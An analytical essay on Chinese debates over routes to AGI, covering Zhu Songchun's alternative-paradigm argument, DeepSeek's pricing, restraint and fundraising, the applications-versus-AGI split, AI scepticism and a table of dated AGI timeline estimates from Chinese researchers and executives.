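In the January 2025 interview that Yuan summarised, Zhu Songchun said that the contest over AGI is less about technology than about "control of the narrative" (叙事权). In his account, Americans present data, computing power and chips as barriers that other countries can't overcome. This makes investors elsewhere lose confidence, so capital flows to the United States and pays for more research there, which widens the gap.

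Zhu's advice was "you do you, and I'll do me" (你打你的、我打我的). The Chinese phrase comes from Mao Zedong, whose military strategy used it to mean refusing to fight on the enemy's terms. Zhu wanted China to build agents that learn from little data and act from values, and to build large simulations of society for testing government policies. He also wanted new research teams and a different way of evaluating scientists.

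DeepSeek released R1 nine days after Zhu's speech at the forum where he gave the interview. R1's success did a lot to weaken the story that only the richest American companies could build leading models, so Zhu was right that the story was vulnerable. But R1 is a language model, the kind of AI he considered a dead end.

In his July 2026 speech, Zhu said that the turmoil in technology shares had confirmed his judgement. This is weak evidence, because companies can lose a lot of money on a technology that works, as many internet companies did around 2000. Zhu draws the same comparison when he argues that Washington tolerates an AI bubble because the data centres and talented people will stay in the US after it bursts, as the fibre-optic cables of the 1990s did. If so, a crash would leave the US well equipped for whatever route came next, including the one Zhu proposes.

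Caixin's May 2026 commentary about giving machines a "heart" is the most explicit about winning. It opens by claiming that "the brute-force era of artificial intelligence is hitting a wall" and that a new paradigm could define China's second growth curve. The heart is the V, for values, in Zhu's CUV framework. The commentary presents the Shanghai incubator that Zhu's institute helped set up as the way to turn this research into businesses. When the commentary appeared, OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling at its new, faster pace for about three months, although OpenAI did not publish the figures until November.

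Advocates of brain-inspired computing put more weight on cost. Zhang Xu, a neuroscientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said in September 2026 that mainstream AI had reached a bottleneck because it depended on graphics chips and huge amounts of data, while brain-inspired AI "blazes a different trail" (另辟蹊径). Science and Technology Daily's *中国科学院院士张旭：类脑智能有望5年内走进千家万户* (2026) reports that he wants small, cheap machines on which hospitals, laboratories and even households could train their own models, and that he is helping to start companies in Shanghai and Guangdong. Such machines would be useful, but Zhang does not explain how they would lead to AGI. Bai and colleagues' editorial on leapfrogging, which a national science programme helped fund, proposes overtaking by combining brain-inspired computing with large models rather than abandoning them.

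The argument has also reached the general press. Shu Yong (2026), an artist who sits on China's national political advisory body, asked in *AI之问* whether language models had entered a "dead end" (死胡同), and listed four alternatives. One is to run small models on phones and in cars, but developers make those models by distilling large ones. To support another, Shu repeats the misleading claim that SpikingBrain matches mainstream models with 2% of the data.

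Some Americans make a similar argument as a warning. William Hannas, the lead author of CSET's studies, told The Washington Times (2025) that developers would have to add modules to language models and eventually give them bodies, and that "China gets this". He and his colleagues recommend that the US government support alternative routes too. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* contrasts China's variety of approaches with an American obsession with AGI.

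### Whether the Americans have only one route

The largest American companies do spend most of their AI money on large models and the data centres that run them. But most of the critics whom Chinese advocates cite work in the West. Caixin's commentary relies on Yann LeCun and Stanford's Fei-Fei Li. It also cites David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind and has raised $1.1 billion for a company that aims to train AI more through reinforcement learning than on human data. Shu's section on world models also begins with LeCun and Li.

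Science and Technology Daily puts all recorded investment in Chinese brain-inspired AI at just over 3 billion yuan. Silver's company alone has raised more than twice that, and DeepSeek's fundraising round was for 50 billion yuan. Private investors in China have not switched to another route, and state institutes have done so only in part. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes how state-funded institutes in Wuhan are exploring embodied routes to AGI, but notes that large models still account for a significant part of China's AI investment.

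### Whether the American route is stalling

The results of 2026 in mathematics and pretraining make a stall look unlikely for now, and so do the rankings. Qi Ruifeng (2026), an AI entrepreneur, reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that by December the best Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked twelfth with a score of 47, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth under the old version of the index, so some of its drop came from a redesign in late October. Qi thinks the new version is fairer because it includes more real software engineering and scientific research.

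Qi suspects that American models have begun to help improve their successors. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* calls it reasonable to predict that automated AI research will soon make the American lead grow rapidly, but adds that China is also pursuing self-improvement, based on a different theory of intelligence that relies on embodied AI. If the prediction is right, overtaking by another route would be harder, because the United States would be advancing faster and better models might also help American researchers find the next route.

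Language models could keep improving and still fall short of general intelligence, since nobody has solved continual learning. That possibility is the best reason to work on other methods, but it gives China an advantage only if a Chinese team finds the missing method first and others can't copy it quickly.

### Why electric cars worked

People who believe in changing lanes usually point to electric cars. In 2000 Wan Gang, an engineer at Audi who later became China's science minister, urged the government to develop them, partly because Chinese carmakers were so far behind in petrol engines. Chan (2025) told a US congressional commission that China now dominates both electric vehicles and lithium batteries. So the idea can work, even against some of the world's strongest industrial companies.

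China gained ground in electric cars partly because the established carmakers had a lot to lose from the switch. Their factories, suppliers and engineers specialised in engines and gearboxes, which electric cars don't need. China also had companies such as BYD that had started out making batteries for phones. The government paid subsidies for more than a decade, and for several years it reserved them in practice for cars with batteries from approved Chinese suppliers. Large cities made number plates for electric cars much easier to get. *Beyond subsidies* (Fan, 2026) argues that engineers, deep supply chains and the ability to carry out policy mattered as much in China's industrial rise as spending did.

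Most importantly, everyone knew that electric cars could work. The main problem was the cost of batteries, which falls as factories gain experience. If the cost falls by 20% every time total production doubles, then after a thousandfold increase (about ten doublings) it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of what it was. A country that subsidises demand increases production and lowers its costs sooner than its rivals, and its manufacturers keep the advantage.

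AI shares some of these conditions. China has many engineers, a government willing to spend, and a large home market where the leading American chatbots are not officially available. But no one has shown that building more simulated children or spiking networks leads to general intelligence. The closest thing AI has to the battery curve is the scaling law, which belongs to the route that the argument's supporters want China to leave.

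Robots come closest to the precedent, because their motors, batteries and sensors get cheaper with volume and China is good at making them. In *从大模型到具身智能*, Wu Zewei (2026), a finance researcher, calls 2026 the first year of mass production for embodied AI. But Wu also writes that embodied AI depends on large models for understanding and on agents for planning, so it is not a separate technology. China could therefore dominate the manufacture of robots and still depend on progress in language models for the robots' intelligence.

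The electric-car precedent is also selective, because people who cite it rarely mention the failures of Chinese industrial policy. *When China's Industrial Policy Works — and When It Doesn't* (Chen and Tang, 2025) studies both the failures and the successes.

### Whether the Americans could follow

An American laboratory would find it much easier to switch to another approach than a maker of petrol engines did. Researchers publish many of their ideas, and the same chips can train a language model, a world model or a robot's policy. Large models have already absorbed one supposed alternative, the ability to understand images and other media. Zhidongxi's *WAIC五位首席科学家交锋* (2026) reports on a debate in Shanghai where Lin Dahua, SenseTime's chief scientist, said that almost all the most advanced models now have this ability. The panel disagreed about whether it extends a language model or is the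 start of something else, but the leading companies have it either way. A Chinese lead would last longer if it depended on factories, special chips or data from millions of working robots, which are harder to copy than published ideas.

The other routes need computing power too. World models learn from video, which takes a lot of processing, and simulated children and robots practise in simulators that run on the same kinds of chips as large language models. A spiking network might eventually need little computing power to run, but SpikingBrain started from a model that somebody else had already trained.

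Finding a new route also requires chips, because researchers have to test many ideas that fail. Huxiu's *美国AI研究员Nathan Lambert中国行* (2026) describes a visit to Chinese laboratories by the American researcher Nathan Lambert, who considers them efficient fast followers. According to Huxiu's summary, the laboratories can do less trial and error with new architectures because they lack computing power.

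Suppose a convincing test of a new architecture takes 2,000 chips for a month, and one idea in 50 succeeds. A laboratory that can spare 4,000 chips runs 24 tests a year and has about a 38% chance of finding at least one good idea. A rival with 20 times as many spare chips runs 480 tests and can expect to find nine or ten. Good researchers don't choose ideas at random, though, and if Liang Wenfeng is right that work on continual learning needs very few chips, the disadvantage is smaller there.

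### Yao and Liang on risk and originality

Yao Shunyu of Tencent thinks China is strongest at replicating discoveries, whereas the overtaking argument requires it to find a new route. At the January 2026 summit that ChinaTalk translated, he said that once someone discovers something, Chinese teams replicate it very quickly and often do better in particular areas, as they did with electric vehicles. He thought China may lack enough people willing to "break new paradigms or take very risky bets". He blamed the economy, the business environment and culture, as well as too much attention to leaderboards, but added that some of the difference may just be time, since OpenAI started earlier.

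Lin Junyang of Alibaba also cited electric cars, but as an example of American boldness. He said wealthy Americans kept investing in early electric cars despite leaking roofs and fatal accidents, and he believed wealthy Chinese would not have done so. On this account, Americans took much of the early risk and China then excelled at mass-producing the cars. China's success with electric cars, the usual precedent for overtaking by changing lanes, would then be partly a result of following well.

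When the moderator asked which company was most likely to lead a new paradigm in 2027, Yao named OpenAI, his former employer. He is optimistic about Chinese companies, but he expects them to do well by following quickly rather than by taking another route, provided that China can get chipmaking machines and the companies can find paying customers.

Liang made a related criticism in a July 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates. He said people often put China a year or two behind the US, but "the real gap is between originality and imitation" (as published by CGTN, 2025), and China would always be a follower unless that changed. He also called innovation expensive, inefficient and sometimes wasteful. DeepSeek could afford some waste at the time because it had no plans to raise money and High-Flyer paid for everything.

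Liang's idea of originality did not involve abandoning language models. DeepSeek's best-known inventions, such as its compressed attention, make them cheaper to train and run. In May 2026 he attributed the whole gap with the US to computing power. This is compatible with his earlier explanation, a lack of originality, if original research wastes a lot of computing power, though it sounds like a change of mind.

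Zhu agrees with Liang about imitation. He told Yuan that the "Battle of the Hundred Models" of 2023, when Chinese companies rushed out similar chatbots, had wasted resources without producing a breakthrough. His proposal to change how China evaluates and rewards scientists would address Yao's complaint about risk and would be worth trying even if Zhu is wrong about language models. Tang Jie told the January panel that people born in the 1990s and 2000s were already more willing to take risks, and that the government could help by giving them more time away from delivering products to customers.

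## Applications first or AGI first

Engineers who deliver products to customers have less time for new research, and Chinese founders disagree about whether the products themselves help that research. Some think pursuing AGI distracts companies from making things people can use. Others think products are the way to AGI, because their use brings in money and data. Liang Wenfeng thinks products are a by-product of AGI research, and that a company makes better products when they aren't its goal.

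### Whether AGI is a distraction

Robin Li, the founder and chief executive of Baidu, comes closest to calling AGI a distraction. In November 2023 he said that "repeatedly developing foundational models is a tremendous waste of social resources" (Fu 2025, *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, Jamestown Foundation). He wanted developers to build many applications on a few large models. At Baidu's 2026 developer conference he said that the industry had moved on from comparing models to putting agents to work. According to Sina's *百度创始人李彦宏提出DAA新指标，为何说智能体将成AI时代新主角？* (2026), he proposed measuring progress by the number of agents active each day, which he thought could pass 10 billion worldwide.

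On 12 November 2026 Li explained why AI had not yet brought the economic benefits people expected. Xinhua reports that he compared AI with electricity, saying that companies have replaced the motor but not redesigned the factory. If a model drafts a contract in a minute and three managers then take two weeks to approve it, a more intelligent model will save almost no time. Li proposes reorganising companies around tasks instead of jobs, and recording what experienced employees know so that agents can use it. He said that Baidu's agents now complete more than a million tasks a week, up from 84,000 a year earlier. But five days later he set a stricter test. Caixin quotes him as saying that AI is a bubble if most companies that use it see no growth in profits, which a count of tasks does not measure.

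Li has a commercial interest in this argument. Ren (2026), in *转向B端、启用孙天祥，百度AI还剩几张底牌？*, observed in July that people comparing China's leading models rarely mentioned Baidu's Ernie any more. A company that has fallen behind in models may want to say that models matter less. In 2023 Li's interest was different, because Baidu hoped to own one of the few models that everyone else would build on.

Li's complaint about waste does not imply that AGI is a distraction. Liang also thinks too many Chinese companies are training large models, and expects three or four to be enough. Baidu still trains models, and released a preview of a new one with 280 billion parameters on the day of Li's speech about factories.

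Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's business in China, said in January 2025 that his company, 01.AI, would leave the largest models to bigger companies that could afford them. It turned to business software, built partly on DeepSeek's models. This is a sensible choice for one company, but not every company can make it, because some have to keep developing the models. Agents became useful enough for Li to count them because some laboratories had kept improving the underlying models.

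### Products as a source of money and data

Yan Junjie of MiniMax is the main example, because he thinks models grow more intelligent through use, Liu reported in July 2026. In the same article, the analyst Zhang Yang explains how this could work. When a programmer corrects a model's code, the company can record both versions. It can also see how users break up a complicated job and at which step the model fails. Zhang thinks such records could determine which company's next model is best.

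If 100,000 programmers each corrected a model 20 times a day, they would produce 2 million examples daily, as many as 40,000 paid experts writing 50 each. Many of the corrections would be trivial, though, and business customers often forbid suppliers to train on their code. DeepSeek has plenty of users, yet Liang said that half of its core researchers were labelling data. This suggests that ordinary use doesn't supply the most valuable examples, or at least that DeepSeek hasn't found a way to extract them.

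The argument that applications can fund AGI research has less support in China so far. In 2025, MiniMax earned about 31 cents in revenue for every dollar it spent on research and development, before subtracting the cost of running its products. Investors paid for most of the research. OpenAI and Anthropic have earned far more from their products, but they also had the strongest models to sell.

### Products as a by-product

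Liang told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek's consumer and business services were by-products (副产物) of its work on AGI. In the version published by National Business Daily, he says a company that has mastered a more advanced technology can easily make products that need a less advanced one. He cited the period after R1's release in early 2025, when rivals were fighting over consumers. DeepSeek did little to keep its new users, and at one point hardly wanted to maintain the service, but they stayed anyway. He compared such opportunities to sesame seeds, and AGI to the watermelon that comes later.

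He also thinks product plans go out of date too quickly to be worth much effort. Six months before the meeting, he said, people would have advised DeepSeek to add advertising and online shopping to its app, and that advice would already have been useless.

R1 is only one case, and Liang admitted that its popularity was unplanned. A laboratory with the same priorities but no parent like High-Flyer might have run out of money before it had any by-products to sell.

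For now, Liang and Yan are working on much the same thing. Liang said the most sensible course for Chinese companies was to put all their effort into general agents, starting with coding and leaving specialised agents for finance or medicine until later. MiniMax also sells coding agents. The two approaches differ more over video generation, which Liang leaves to others. Video generation may still attract investors. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that Kling, a video generator owned by the app company Kuaishou, has chosen banks for a share listing that aims to raise more than $1 billion.

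### How DeepSeek's restraint works

Liang calls DeepSeek's strategy restraint (克制). The company offers few products, publishes its models and charges less than it could. He argues that this improves the odds of reaching AGI, because a company that tries to take everything makes enemies and spreads its staff too thin.

Liang supports it with an argument about competition. Suppose AI eventually accounts for a tenth or a fifth of the economy. A company that wants 5% of the world's GDP will lose to one content with 1%, which will lose to one that would accept 0.1%, and so on until the share is too small to sustain a company. The argument works if customers see little difference between the models, and Liang expects the remaining differences to come down to cost, timing and user experience. But customers still pay much more for the best American models, so the argument doesn't fit today's market,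 though it may fit a later one.

DeepSeek sets the price of its API, the service through which other companies' programs use its models, so that new hardware pays for itself in about ten months. If a server costs 3 million yuan, it should bring in 300,000 yuan a month. Liang expects Nvidia chips to last five years, in which time the server would bring in 18 million yuan, six times its cost. This is probably what he means by saying that ten months corresponds to a sixfold profit. He would write off Huawei's chips after three years at most, in which time they would bring in up to 3.6 times their cost. The revenue also has to cover electricity, staff and research.

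Sixfold is not obviously modest. In the transcript Huxiu published, someone at the meeting says ten months is too profitable, and Liang agrees there is room to cut the price. He calls it restrained because he could charge more. He says doubling it would hardly reduce use and would nearly double revenue, while lowering it would attract few new customers.

One of his own stories doesn't quite fit this account. DeepSeek once priced a model high because it feared too much demand, then cut the price to a quarter of that, and employees cheered in the company's group chat. A high price limits demand only if customers care about price. Perhaps they cared at the original price but not at the lower one.

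Publishing the models limits what DeepSeek can charge, because anyone with enough chips can run them and sell access. Liang reasons that if DeepSeek spends 1 yuan to process some text and charges 6, a rival that runs the same model less efficiently, at a cost of 20 yuan, can't compete. But if DeepSeek charged 100 yuan, the rival could charge 50 and take its customers. So he thinks open models cost DeepSeek nothing as long as it keeps its price near six times its cost.

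This depends on rivals being very inefficient. A rival with costs of 3 yuan could charge 5 and still make a profit. Huxiu's August article on DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot says that CoreWeave and other American cloud companies now compete to offer new open models as soon as they appear, and these companies have a strong incentive to lower their costs. Moonshot seems less relaxed than Liang. It released Kimi K3 under its own licence, which is meant to let it earn more from other companies' use of the model.

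### Whether the fundraising fits

DeepSeek used to follow a rule of no fundraising, no listing and no commercialisation, according to Tencent Technology. In 2026 it dropped the rule against fundraising and began preparing for a listing. It raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in its first outside round, at a valuation of about 367.5 billion yuan before the new money. Liang invested 20 billion yuan, the battery maker CATL invested 5 billion, and NetEase, JD.com and IDG Capital invested 3 billion each.

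Liang said a stable team was the one thing DeepSeek could not give up, and that the company's first funding round had made staff less likely to leave because their share options were now worth a lot. He wanted to spend the money on chips. Keeping staff and buying chips don't require DeepSeek to chase users or raise prices. Liang also supplied up to two fifths of the money himself, which should limit pressure from other investors. The round therefore fits his idea of restraint, which limits how much a company takes from its customers and rivals but not how much it spends.

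The next round is harder to reconcile with it. By October DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion more, and Peng notes reports that the total could reach $15 billion. Yet Liang had said in May that revenue of about $1 billion a year would cover research and all other costs. The new money must be mainly for a much larger stock of chips. Chips used for research earn nothing directly. Those that serve customers can pay for themselves in ten months with enough customers, but Liang expects demand from businesses to be limited until the technology improves.

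Investors of this size will eventually want profits, and a listing would add public shareholders who have not agreed to wait for AGI. But Liang said that if progress stopped, DeepSeek could put all its effort into selling access to its models, and that alone might support a listed company.

### What the companies earn and spend

| Company | Business | Recent capital | Value in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
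| DeepSeek | Cheap API; hoped in May for several hundred million dollars from businesses in 2026 | Over 50 billion yuan, with at least $12 billion more being raised in October | $71 billion |
| Zhipu | Mostly installations on customers' own systems in 2025 | About 4 billion yuan from its Hong Kong listing; seeks 15 billion in Shanghai | $67 billion |
| Moonshot | Subscriptions and API | About $7.5 billion in 2026 | $50 billion |
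| MiniMax | $79 million in revenue and $253 million in research spending in 2025 | About HK$16 billion from new shares and convertible bonds | $15 billion |

According to Huxiu's August article, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot were together worth about $188 billion, some 90 times their estimated annual revenue. Huxiu says this ratio is clearly higher than for OpenAI and Anthropic. Such valuations make sense only if investors expect enormous growth, and they can change quickly. Liu reports that Zhipu's market value fell from about HK$1 trillion to HK$415 billion within weeks.

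China's largest technology companies are better able to fund AI with income from their other businesses, but even they are finding it expensive. Alibaba and Tencent together spent about 120 billion yuan ($18 billion) on AI-related capital projects in one quarter, and Alibaba announced a sale of new shares to raise HK$80 billion. Kyle Chan's *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (April 2026) put the planned capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion for the year. By October, their plans totaled as much as $740 billion, according to figures in Fortune.

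These figures make it difficult for any of the four start-ups to put off commercial work for long. They need revenue to justify the next round of investment, which will pay for training the next model. Zhipu and MiniMax face the most direct pressure because their shares trade every day. Zhang Yang expects all four to end up selling tokens, since a company has to negotiate each installation separately but can sell access to a model repeatedly.

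### The sceptics who think AI is oversold

Some Chinese critics doubt the promises that both kinds of company make. Mei Hong, a Peking University professor and former president of the China Computer Federation, argued in December 2024 that people generalise isolated successes "without regard to context, leading to overpromises", as Fu quotes him. A company that sees an agent repair software may promise the same reliability in a hospital, where no automatic test shows whether the agent was right. Progress in 2026 has been greatest in mathematics and coding, so it doesn't refute this objection. In April 2025 Sun Weimin, chief engineer of China's internet regulator, said large models were still far from being real tools of production. That is out of date for programming but may still be true of many other jobs.

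In July 2025, the economist Wu Xiaoying of Peking University compared AI to the Solow paradox, named after Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth did pick up about a decade later, so the comparison supports Robin Li's view, that benefits arrive after companies reorganise, at least as much as the view that they will never arrive.

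Other critics in Fu's article object mainly to duplicated spending, which someone who expects AGI soon could also oppose. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned that provinces building the same AI projects would end up with overcapacity and bad debts. Xi Jinping asked in July 2025 whether every province should really be developing AI, computing power and electric cars.

Fu calls scepticism about large models the prevailing consensus, but the only survey supporting this claim dates from March 2023. Fu acknowledges in a footnote that the survey came out before China's first AI chatbot and that some experts may have changed their minds since. The article is better evidence that respected people can openly criticise the AI boom than that most experts share their doubts.

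In April 2025 Zhu Songchun called the field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance", and he has said that most people at companies who talk about AGI use the word to raise money. This accusation does not fit DeepSeek well, because the company announced its interest in AGI in 2023 and took no outside investment until 2026. It is more plausible for companies whose valuations depend on AGI while their revenue comes from ordinary software work, though a founder can believe in AGI and also know that investors like to hear about it. Zhu's own institute has AGI in its name and depends on state support, so it also benefits from the word when raising public money.

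### America chasing AGI, China chasing applications

American commentators often say that the United States is chasing AGI while China focuses on using AI. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, have both criticised the United States for this. Chan gives a more careful version in his testimony to a congressional committee. He says Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout the economy, not to achieve AGI, but notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI. In his view, Chinese companies are concentrating on efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical products such as robots.

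Chan attributes these priorities partly to a lack of chips and capital, so a company that sells cheap, efficient models may not prefer them to AGI. Liang, for example, would train a much larger model if he could afford one.

CSET agrees with Schmidt and Shanahan that the American focus on language models is too narrow, but says that they overlook China's state-sponsored pursuit of AGI, which continues alongside the spread of applications. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) likewise argues that Beijing treats frontier breakthroughs and wide use as mutually reinforcing. State institutes such as Zhu's show that the government funds AGI research, but not that it values AGI as much as applications, and programmes such as AI Plus suggest that applications come first. Chan and CSET disagree less than they seem to, since a government can put applications first and still fund AGI research.

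The contrast is weakest on the American side. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies most closely associated with AGI, sell roughly 50 times as much AI as DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot combined. Chan himself says that American companies earn far more directly from their models. But developers download Chinese open models more than American ones, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (Shen, 2026) cites executives and investors who say China is ahead in getting AI to everyday users. One of them works for Alibaba's cloud business, which sells the computing power behind such applications.

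CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* accepts that the two countries are heading in different directions, but argues that this contrast hides more basic questions, such as how well each country can spread new technology and how much capital its markets can supply. The contrast also hides differences within China, where Liang's stated aim is much closer to OpenAI's than to Robin Li's.

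## When Chinese leaders and scientists expect AGI

Robin Li and Liang Wenfeng have given very different answers about when AGI will arrive. In May 2024, Li told a conference in Paris that it was "more than 10 years away", according to NBC Bay Area. Two months later, Liang told a Chinese interviewer that it could take "two, five, or ten years", in ChinaTalk's translation, but would happen in our lifetimes. Liang's wide range suggests he was very unsure of the timing.

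### The dated estimates

Few prominent people in China have publicly predicted when AGI will arrive, and no senior official seems to have done so. The implied years below are counted from when each person spoke.

| Speaker and date | Estimate | Implied years | What has to arrive | View of the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, March 2024 | Perhaps 5 years on a specific definition; not within 10 or 20 for human-like imagination | By 2029; after 2034 or 2044 | Success at tasks people can define; then imagination as well | Large models are important but may not be enough |
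| Robin Li, chief executive of Baidu, May 2024 | More than 10 years | After 2034 | AI as smart as a human | Nobody knows how to get there |
| Zhang Yaqin, dean at Tsinghua, June 2024 | 15 to 20 years | 2039 to 2044 | Passing a "new Turing test" in information, physical and biological tasks | Large models first, then new algorithms |
| Liang Wenfeng, founder of DeepSeek, July 2024 | 2, 5 or 10 years | 2026, 2029 or 2034 | No definition given | Language, mathematics and code, and several media |
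| Huang Tiejun, chairman of BAAI, 2024 | 20 years | 2044 | Human-like perception and every human ability, at far greater speed | Large models, embodied AI and brain emulation together |
| Zhang Yaqin, March 2025 | 15 to 20 years | 2040 to 2045 | Beating most people at most tasks | Large models, then robots, then links to living things |
| Kai-Fu Lee, chief executive of 01.AI, February 2026 | 2 to 3 years | 2028 or 2029 | Ability to complete 90% of human tasks | Teams of agents |

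The sources for these estimates vary in quality. Zhang gave his 2024 estimate in an essay he wrote for his institute, and Robin Li appears to have given his in English. Li Hang's estimate comes from a panel discussion in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024), whose author used machine translation and checked it only for obvious errors. Huang's is quoted in Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. Lee's is the least direct, since it comes from *Changjian JIANG in Conversation with Kaifu LEE* (2026), a short English summary of a broadcast.

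Other leading figures prefer to talk about stages rather than dates. In July 2026 Tang Jie of Zhipu said that AI was starting to understand and reason and that "the next step will be AGI", according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*.

### How the definition changes the date

Li Hang accepted that AGI might arrive within five years, as Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang had suggested, but only under a specific definition. He said AI can usually learn a task if people can define it clearly and measure success. He considered emotion, creativity and free will to be phenomena of life, not tasks. He also didn't expect AI to catch up with people's ability to daydream and imagine things within ten or twenty years.

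Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of BAAI, disagreed about emotion. He suggested that it works as a reward function, the part of a learning system that scores outcomes as good or bad, and that a model could learn it from enough data. If he is right, emotion is something Li Hang thinks AI can learn. The two men could give different dates for AGI even if they expected the same technical progress.

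Li Hang also predicted that AI would be able to prove mathematical theorems. By late 2026, AI had solved problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. If those proofs count as creative work, they are a reason to shorten his longer estimate, though they provide little evidence about emotion or free will.

Zhang Yaqin's forecast shows the effect of definitions even more clearly. Chen Zishuai (2025), in *中国工程院院士张亚勤在博鳌接受《环球时报》专访*, reports that he defines AGI as surpassing the great majority of people at the great majority of tasks, where "great majority" means more than 95%. He expects to get there in three stages:

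1. Information intelligence, in which large models converse and produce images and video at a human level, takes about 5 years.
2. Physical intelligence, which includes humanoid robots, takes about 10 years.
3. Biological intelligence, which connects large models to living things through brain-computer interfaces, takes about 15 to 20 years.

His definition doesn't seem to require the third stage. A system that did both office work and physical work better than 95% of people would already qualify, even without a link to anyone's brain. On that reading, AGI would arrive around 2035 on his timetable. Someone who defines AGI as only human-level work with information could use the same timetable to predict 2030.

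In June 2026, Yu Qian, chairman of the self-driving company QCraft, told China Securities Journal that AI had almost entered the AGI era in the digital world but still drove far worse than people do in the physical world. He had a reason to stress that gap, because he was selling a better "brain" for physical AI.

Lee's early date also depends on wording. AiNews' *Kai-Fu Lee Says 2026 Will Be the Year of AI Agents* says he defines AGI as AI that does 90% of tasks better than 90% of people. For 2028 or 2029, he forecasts only that AI will be able to complete 90% of human tasks. AI could complete a task without doing it better than most people, so he may expect AGI, by his own definition, somewhat later.

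AGI may also arrive gradually rather than on a particular day. At the January 2026 summit, Yao Shunyu of Tencent described self-learning as a gradual change. Lin Junyang of Alibaba said that even ChatGPT had felt like linear progress to people who worked on large models. If they are right, people watching the same models improve could disagree by several years about when AGI began.

### Whether believers in scaling expect AGI sooner

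Those with more confidence in scaling seem to expect AGI sooner. Liang, who believes in scaling, gave ten years as his longest estimate in 2024, while Huang and Zhang Yaqin, who wanted to add other methods, said about twenty. But Huang and Zhang also set more requirements. Huang's definition requires AGI to perceive the world as people do and work orders of magnitude faster, and Zhang's timetable includes robots and biology. Because Liang did not define AGI in his answer, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from confidence in scaling.

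The other estimates don't fit the pattern well. Li Hang said scaling hadn't reached its limits, yet his longer estimate was among the most cautious. Zhang Hongjiang, the panel's strongest believer in scaling, said people who expected it to hit limits soon were "not real practitioners", but he gave no date in his answer about AGI. Lee's company had stopped trying to train the largest models a year before he gave the earliest date. Robin Li, who also puts applications first, gave one of the later dates.

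Zhu Songchun, the clearest critic of scaling, is hard to place on a timeline because he counts Tong Tong as an AGI agent. By his definition, AGI already exists in an early form and still has to develop.

With only seven estimates from six people, one more interview could change the picture.

### Who has changed their estimate

Most of these people spoke before reasoning models and agents appeared, but few have publicly revised their dates since. Liang has become less specific, and in May 2026 he gave investors no date for continual learning. In the version of his remarks published by National Business Daily, he says that no model deserves to be called next-generation until it can keep learning, and that until then DeepSeek can only make its models cheaper, better and faster. The two years he mentioned in 2024 ended in July 2026, apparently without such a model.

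He has changed his mind more about the route to AGI. In 2024 he named three bets: mathematics and code, multimodality, and natural language. He chose mathematics and code because they are closed systems in which a computer can check the answers, so a model might reach a high level by teaching itself, as in Go. The mathematical results of 2026 support that bet. He also thought AGI might require multimodality and contact with the real world, but by 2026 he treated images and sound as useful components rather than part of intelligence itself.

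Zhang Yaqin estimated in June 2024 that AGI was 15 to 20 years away, and he gave the same range in March 2025, after DeepSeek had released R1. This moved his expected date nine months later. The change is small and he was probably using round numbers, but it doesn't suggest that R1 made him more optimistic.

Zhang's 2024 essay also predicted that 2025 would be the "ChatGPT moment" for driverless cars, when they would match an experienced human driver in a large city with complicated traffic. Yu's comment a year later suggests that this was too early. But Campbell (2026), who interviewed Robin Li for Time, reports that Baidu's robotaxis are expanding into other countries, so the technology was in use by then.

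Huang's prediction has been more consistent. Logogram finds that it has stayed at about 2045 since 2015, when he expected AGI to run on analog hardware that imitated the brain. He has since come to favour a completely different method, next-token prediction, which suggests that his date never depended closely on the method.

Tang has become more optimistic about progress while adopting a stricter definition of AGI. In his May 2026 post about engineering tricks, which AI Frontline reproduced, he also argued that AGI should mean humanity's collective intelligence, not the intelligence of one person. It should be able to create something as profound as the theory of relativity, a standard he credits to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. An AI that outperformed every accountant and programmer in China would not qualify. If Tang now predicted a later date for AGI than he would have a year earlier,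 the only reason might be that he changed the definition.

Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has made predictions about the steps towards AGI. In a February 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, he was confident that Moonshot could train a model using 10²⁶ operations within a year. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has 32 billion active parameters. By the 6ND rule, using that much computation would have required about 520 trillion training tokens, many times more than laboratories use. Moonshot evidently missed the target by a wide margin but still built a strong model. Yang also expected that by 2025 or 2026 most of a model's computation would involve data the model had generated itself. This prediction looks closer to what happened, since reinforcement learning trains models on their own attempts.

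### What surveys add

No recent survey seems to have asked a representative sample of Chinese AI researchers when they expect AGI. Zeng Yi's survey on "strong AI", an older term for AI with general human-like intelligence, came out in March 2023. That was before reasoning models and useful agents, so the survey is now mainly a historical record.

In a 2016 international survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Of the 352 who replied, those who had taken their first degrees in Asia gave it an even chance within 30 years, while those who had taken theirs in North America said 74. The Asian group included people from several countries, and many may have worked elsewhere by then, so the result doesn't measure opinion in China.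 But it doesn't support the idea that Asian researchers have always been more cautious about AGI.

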